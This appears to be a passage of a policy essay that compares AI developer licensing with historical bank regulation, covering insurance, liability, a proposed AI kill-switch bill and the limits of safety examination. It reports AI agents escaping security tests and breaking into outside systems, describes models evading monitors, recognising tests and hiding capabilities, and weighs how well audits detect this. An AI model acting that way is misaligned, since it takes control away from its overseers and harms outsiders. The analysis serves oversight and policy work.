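Most of the GENIUS Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. The Comptroller's office has finalized its rules for stablecoin issuers in a document of more than 700 pages. These rules will probably set the baseline for other regulators, according to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*. But banks are contesting the charters the office has granted to cryptocurrency companies.

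These are national trust charters. A trust bank traditionally looks after other people's property, and usually takes no ordinary deposits and makes no loans. The National Bank Act lets the Comptroller charter a bank whose operations are limited to those of a trust company and related activities. Duke University reports that the Comptroller's office adopted a rule in February 2026 allowing trust banks to do other business, and said the rule clarified powers the office already had. Critics answer that a bank can add "related activities" to a trust business but cannot replace the trust business with them.

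The Independent Community Bankers of America sued the OCC on October 2, as Williams (2026) reported in *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*. The case threatens 21 charters. Sanneh (2026), in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*, thinks the challengers have an easier case now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If an AI licensing law left important terms vague, a court could likewise cancel licenses years after officials had granted them.

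Duke University also predicts that the government will bail out stablecoin holders, although the law gives them no insurance. That would be a worse deal for taxpayers than the 1864 guarantee, because national banks paid a tax on their notes and the Treasury had first claim on a failed bank's assets.

### Deposits and insurance for AI developers

An assurance bond could work well as a penalty for breaking a definite rule. Suppose a developer has to deposit $1 billion of Treasury bonds before a large training run, and forfeits $50 million each time it fails to report a break-in by its AI agents. The developer would still earn interest on the bonds, as national banks did, and everyone would know the penalty in advance.

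The size of a bond to cover accidents is much harder to set. A national bank deposited more government bonds as it issued more notes, but the damage an AI developer could cause does not rise in step with anything officials can count so easily. A developer can also harm people before it has sold a model to anyone.

Insurance ties up less of a developer's money, because the developer pays a yearly premium and the insurer holds the reserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk now falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers therefore haven't priced it, and some have begun to exclude it. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer explicit coverage in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. Several of the report's contributors work for insurers, which would gain from such a market,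 but they also warn that AI is becoming harder to insure.

One reason is that many customers depend on the same few models. Three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business uses. If an insurer covered 1,000 businesses and 800 of them were split evenly among the three, a flaw in one supplier's model could affect about 267 policyholders in the same week. Illinois banks had a similar problem in 1861, when most of them held southern bonds.

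Very large losses are mostly uninsured already. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He estimates that even companies with several of the largest available policies have at most $20 billion of coverage in total.

### Extending the bill to owners and taxpayers

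Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. This is hard when nobody fully understands how the model works, and when one company trained it, a second adapted it and a third deployed it. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, adds that these companies may be in different countries, with different courts and standards of compensation.

Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. This would put victims closer to the position of a noteholder, but they would still have to prove that the developer's model caused their loss, whereas a noteholder could identify the bank responsible from the name on the note.

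Congress could also revive double liability. The old law limited what shareholders owed to the face value of their shares. Face value is now often less than a cent a share, so a new law would need another measure, such as the amount originally invested. Investors who had put $40 billion into a developer could then owe up to $40 billion more, which would give them good reason to ask about safety before investing. The money would be hard to collect if the shares traded on a stock exchange, because investors who heard about an accident early could sell to others who hadn't.

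For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues suggest several arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. They also think governments may have to provide a backstop. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped offering terrorism coverage, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers reacted in the same way.

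But a developer that expects the government to pay has less reason to be careful. Trout would therefore have the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. Tran asks why taxpayers should support this private risk at all, since AI does not clearly provide a public good the way vaccines do. The Treasury's guarantee of banknotes was easier to defend because it covered a known quantity of notes and the Treasury got all its money back. A guarantee against AI catastrophes would have no natural limit, and the developer might have little left for the government to recover.

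### Shutdown as a form of redemption

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23. It would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offered the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down.

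The department could order such steps after a "covered incident," for example when a system's unintended behavior kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Officials could also act before anyone was hurt, if a system resisted a lawful shutdown, hid its capabilities from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer had not intended.

Suppose a widely used model disables the software that monitors it. The department consults the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, then orders the developer to shut the model down. The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The developer can also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. This procedure is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June 2026, but it would do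 little for a company whose customers left before a judge ruled.

Anyone with a banknote could redeem it without an official's permission, and each redemption slightly reduced what the bank owed, whereas under the bill one department decides for everyone. The bill mentions returning users to an earlier version of a model as a possible response. That is closer to redemption because users exchange a doubtful product for one they trust more.

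A shutdown can also hurt people who depend on the product, as Indiana's shrinking supply of notes did after 1854. Shutting down the models of one of the three leading suppliers could interrupt work at thousands of companies. The bill requires the department to consider such disruption to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

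A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. A developer with $40 billion of yearly revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper for a while, unless a court also ordered it to comply. If the developer had already published its model's weights, no order could recover the copies on other people's computers.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

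### Accidents during tests

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach of Hugging Face. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the agent responsible had escaped from a security test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the agent ran partly on a model OpenAI had not yet released.

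Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

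The bill might not cover any of these cases. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the system must be one the company offers to others. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exception ended when the agent left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," and an incident would still not be covered if the model had no outside users. Congress could fix this by covering any test that affects a system outside the company.

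These break-ins also show why the financial rules suit AI less well than they suited banknotes. A merchant could refuse a note from a bank she didn't trust, but Hugging Face had no choice about being involved in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed the following week that its models were responsible. If a criminal had carried out the attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have found anyone to sue.

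Money also cannot undo every harm. A company can pay to rebuild its servers, but it cannot make stolen medical records private again. If an AI system helped someone spread a dangerous disease, compensation might support the victims' families without restoring what they had lost.

### Why a large reserve could still be too small

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious accident. The accident would have a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $1 trillion. The developer holds a $50 billion reserve, far more than commercial insurers would provide.

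| Accident | Yearly chance | Average yearly harm | Covered by the reserve | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.9% | $9 million | $9 million | $0 |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1,000 million | $50 million | $950 million |
| Total | 1% | $1,009 million | $59 million | $950 million |

The reserve would fully cover nine out of ten accidents but only about 6% of the expected harm. Doubling it to $100 billion would raise that share to only 11%.

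These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumed cost of the rare accident. If the worst case cost $100 billion, the same $50 billion reserve would leave about 46% uncovered. Nobody knows how much the worst case would cost. A trillion-dollar claim would use up nearly all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion.

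### The judgment-proof problem

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this as the judgment-proof problem, after the legal term for someone too poor to pay a court judgment.

In the same example, suppose the developer's only assets are its $50 billion reserve, and a safety measure costing $300 million a year would rule out the trillion-dollar accident. At a 0.1% chance of the accident each year, the measure would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, so it is well worth the cost to society. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so the measure would reduce its own losses by an average of just $50 million a year, and the developer would save money by going without it. Strict liability does not change this, because a court still cannot collect more than the company has.

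Compulsory insurance would help a little. If the developer also had to carry $20 billion of coverage, and the insurer charged the average cost of the risk, the safety measure would reduce its premium by $20 million a year, raising its total gain from the measure to $70 million. The developer would now adopt a measure costing $60 million but would still reject the one costing $300 million.

Trout doubts that this is the main problem at the largest companies. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay an unexpected $20 billion bill, while many AI startups might go bankrupt. Some of those startups have grown much larger since then. He chose $20 billion because insurers could plausibly cover it, so his conclusion does not apply to a loss of $1 trillion.

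He worries more about the race for market share. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition, but someone who expects AI to transform the world might plausibly accept a large financial risk to be first. But Shavell's basic model leaves out the future profits that a bankrupt company would lose, so a developer that expects to earn a great deal might take more care than the example implies.

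### Insurance for nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem when private companies began building nuclear power plants. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to have insurance and limited their liability for an accident. Under the current version, each large reactor has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. With nearly a hundred reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining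 victims.

The second layer resembles the mutual guarantee among Indiana's banks, since each owner can lose money through another's mistake. A similar arrangement among AI developers would spread the cost across fewer companies. Five developers contributing $160 million each would raise $800 million. They would have to contribute about $3.1 billion each to match the nuclear total.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed that an AI's developer alone should be liable for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, up to a limit and without proof of carelessness. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would know the most they might have to pay.

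However, the limit would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example, a developer with $50 billion of assets gained $50 million a year by preventing the trillion-dollar accident. If the law limited its liability to $16 billion, it would gain only $16 million a year. Congress accepted such a limit in 1957 partly because companies would not build reactors without one. AI developers have already invested heavily without that protection, so they have a weaker case for it.

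Nuclear accidents are also easier to deal with afterward, because a reactor has a known owner and location. Tran therefore counts a reactor accident as a relatively simple risk, even though its effects can last for decades. Tran puts attacks on critical infrastructure in a more complex group of risks that require several countries to respond quickly.

### What financial security could still do

Compulsory insurance could work well for an accident like a break-in at another company. Suppose a model under test destroys a hospital group's records and causes $1 billion of damage. If the developer is a startup with few assets, the hospitals might wait years for part of their money. With insurance and strict liability, they would have a good chance of being paid in full. The policy would have to cover harm to outsiders and include accidents during testing, which a company might prefer to leave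 out.

Insurers could also charge careless developers more. If two developers buy $1 billion of coverage, and the insurer thinks one has a 0.9% yearly chance of an accident and the other 0.3%, their premiums should differ by about $6 million a year. That is too little to change the plans of a company that spends billions on training. But an insurer can also refuse to cover a developer until it fixes a weakness, and if the law requires coverage, the refusal would stop the developer from operating.

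Insurers have sometimes made a new technology safer. Trout and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical hazards. They also describe a project that pooled data on medical malpractice claims and helped reduce deaths. In other industries, though, insurers have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

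A company may also take less care when someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance needs to go with rules about who is responsible and what precautions they must take. Insurers can also reduce the problem by making the company pay the first part of any loss. A reserve avoids the problem better than insurance because the developer loses its own money.

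Trout would require coverage only for catastrophes, because companies already have a commercial reason to prevent smaller accidents that drive customers away. This argument is persuasive for accidents that harm customers but weaker for a billion-dollar accident that harms an outsider, because customers may not care enough to leave. He prefers a single mutual insurer owned by the developers, which could afford to study unusual risks and would not have to compete on price. He would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it owns alone, since that would leave the risk inside the company.

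Every version depends on distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Insurers usually do this with records of past losses, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. At that rate, last year's accidents are of little use in predicting next year's, so insurers would have to rely on tests of the models themselves.

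## Whether examiners could measure the safety of an AI developer

Like insurers, officials deciding whether a developer should keep its license would have to rely on tests of its models. They could enforce the license's conditions only as far as examiners could verify compliance.

Checking a bank's reserve was fairly simple for the Comptroller's examiner. Suppose a country bank in 1866 owes $100,000 and must hold 15% in reserve. The examiner counts $5,000 of coin and greenbacks in the vault and confirms that a Chicago bank holds another $9,000 for it. The reserve is 14%, so the bank is $1,000 short. A second examiner would get the same answer. The examiner knew what to measure, although bankers could deceive him with borrowed coin, as they had in Michigan.

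The reserve ratio was still only a substitute for what officials cared about. Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that an environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure. Regulators therefore set minimums for things they can measure, such as capital and liquid assets. AI examiners can also measure things, such as test scores and blocked attacks, but they have very few past disasters from which to learn which of these numbers predict harm.

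### What examiners can look at now

In a capability test, an examiner gives a model tasks and records which ones it completes. Success proves that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better setup. The strongest models also complete most of the available tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

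Models also sometimes recognize when they are being tested, as OpenAI reports in its 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, so good behavior during a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has only taught models to do well on tests of alignment. Banks have adapted to measurements in a similar way. Tarullo describes an international rule that required banks to hold capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. Banks responded by making many promises that lasted just under a year.

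Safeguard tests measure how well a model's filters stop dangerous requests. If testers make 3,000 attempts and the filters block them all, the testers can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 attempts like theirs would succeed. But if one in 1,000 did succeed, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker might also use a method the testers hadn't thought of.

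A filter can also fail between tests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, and that the gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

Incident reports show what has gone wrong only if the company notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company found three break-ins by its models by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what the models did. The search missed some transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR.

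Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An outside examiner's request helped uncover an incident the company had missed. But relying on the second search requires trusting both the scan and Claude's review.

A company may also withhold what it knows. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of an old German-language wiki for many months before disclosing it.

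Security audits come closest to bank examination. An auditor can list everyone able to copy a model's weights, check that each copy leaves a record, and hire people to attempt a theft. If they succeed, the security is too weak, but even if they fail, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might succeed. An audit also can't show whether the model is safe to use.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section laid out much like one, which divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, into eight main claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models are severely misaligned across many situations without its knowledge. If they are, it considers its precautions only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm. An examiner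 can see from these two estimates that the argument depends heavily on Anthropic's ability to detect misalignment.

Combining such judgments into a total is harder for the examiner. Suppose tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and monitoring would miss its harmful actions 20% of the time. Both would fail 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but could fail as much as 20% of the time if the failures had the same cause, such as the model being better at covert action than Anthropic had estimated. Anthropic lists that possibility among the limitations of its argument.

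### What METR could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report show how much a competent outsider can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing.

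Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing the unpublished examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

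The review is therefore less reassuring than its conclusion sounds. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with each better model, and METR had already failed to find the limits of Mythos 5's abilities in its own tests.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving a METR team the employee-like access Amodei had promised outside evaluators. The team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That was less than half as many as the Federal Reserve assigned to each of the largest banks in 2014.

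In November METR published two reports that drew on extensive private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A bank examiner who was unsure how much coin a bank held could usually have found out with more access to its vault.

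Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders could not fully check its reasoning.

An examiner who can't measure a risk precisely can still identify a poor argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

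*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) says that METR is too small, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A licensing law could give examiners permanent authority and ban conflicts of interest, as the 1864 Act did for the Comptroller, but it could not give them a better way to interpret ambiguous evidence.

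### When bank examiners could count and still failed

Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervision can be poor even when examiners can count a bank's assets. The bank quadrupled in size in a few years by serving mainly start-ups and technology companies. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose.

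The bank reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was negative $3 billion. Federal rules let a bank of its size leave losses on its bonds out of its regulatory capital unless it sold the bonds, so its official capital ratios stayed well above the minimum.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed it that morning.

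Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, finds that supervisors underestimated the danger and responded slowly to the problems they did identify. In July 2022 the bank lacked the cash buffer that its own stress test required, but supervisors took no action. They may have accepted the managers' argument that the shortfall was merely "operational." When the bank's models later gave bad results, the bank changed their assumptions, and supervisors still did not act quickly or firmly.

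He concludes that supervision sometimes fails badly even when the officials in charge want it to be strict. He also warns against judging it only by failed banks, since nobody hears about the failures that supervisors prevented. Overall, the research he cites suggests that supervision has made banks safer.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure suggests that AI examiners would need more than a good measure of safety. The bank's losses were easy to calculate, but the capital rule excluded them and supervisors hesitated to act. AI examiners could also leave known risks out of their rules or hesitate to act, and they do not yet have an agreed way to measure safety.

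### More models than examiners

METR published summaries of its tests of Mythos 5 on June 9 and of Mythos 5.1 on September 1. For the later model, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

If five developers each released a model every twelve weeks, examiners would have about 22 models to examine a year. One team spending ten business days on each would need 220 business days, nearly a full working year. More thorough ten-week examinations would take 1,100 business days, which would require more than four teams working all year.

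The federal government is poorly prepared to measure the safety of AI developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the annual budget of the government's testing office at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Thomas thinks a good AI engineer earns $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. The office, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

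A short deadline would make the staff shortage more dangerous if developers could release a model whenever officials missed the deadline, as under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined. Suppose officials have 30 days to test each model, each test takes 20 days, and three developers submit models on the same day. A single team would finish on days 20, 40 and 60, so two of the three models could be released before the government had finished testing them. Congress could let officials extend the deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons, but that would help only if the office then had enough staff to do the tests.

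The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would also provide an outside check on the NSA's director, who now sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it.

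Examiners also need access to companies, which a national bank could not refuse. Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot similar to a bank examination, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot as an assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute for the second time in a month.

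### Conditions that an examiner could check

Examiners could check a model's safety as they check a bank's reserve ratio only if the safety test had a known error rate and developers could not train their models just to pass it. An independent laboratory could estimate the error rate by secretly training 50 models to misbehave and 50 to behave well, then asking examiners to tell them apart.

Suppose the examiners' test catches 48 of the 50 bad models and wrongly flags one of the good ones. If 5% of real models were dangerous, a model that passed would have about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the test caught only half of the bad models, the chance would be 2.6%. These figures assume that real misalignment is as easy to detect as the kind the laboratory planted. Finding out whether that is true would be the most important advance for licensing.

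*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes public, standardized tests with formal reasoning checks. Taylor set up CAISI and now runs an AI company. A computer can check a formal proof, so no one has to trust the proof's author. Engineers might prove, for example, that an agent's software prevents it from altering its own logs. It is much harder to define "does not try to escape human control" precisely enough to prove.

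Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying developers' safety claims because the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants developers and outside investigators to first publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and other companies can copy what works. This is a strong objection to a license that certifies a model as safe, but a weaker one to a license that requires companies to produce the evidence.

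Until better tests exist, Congress could rely mostly on conditions about how a developer works:

| Condition | What an examiner could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot alter their own logs | Whether an attempt to alter them succeeds | Whether anyone reads the logs |
| The developer reports every break-in within a set time | Whether the reports match the logs | Incidents that left no clear record |
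| Examiners get full access for ten weeks before a release | The dates and the permissions they received | Dangers that their tests cannot detect |
| The developer publishes the evidence for its safety claims | Whether each claim has data and a method behind it | Whether redacted evidence would change the conclusion |

Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on such conditions alone. Tarullo finds that its supervisors focused almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much it had. An examiner could likewise approve an AI developer's impressive monitoring policy without learning whether the monitoring works.

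An examiner could measure how often a developer detects break-ins by its own agents by secretly staging 20 harmless ones and counting how many the developer detects. If it detects 17, its detection rate is 85%. A license could require a rate of 95% and suspend large training runs until the developer reaches it.
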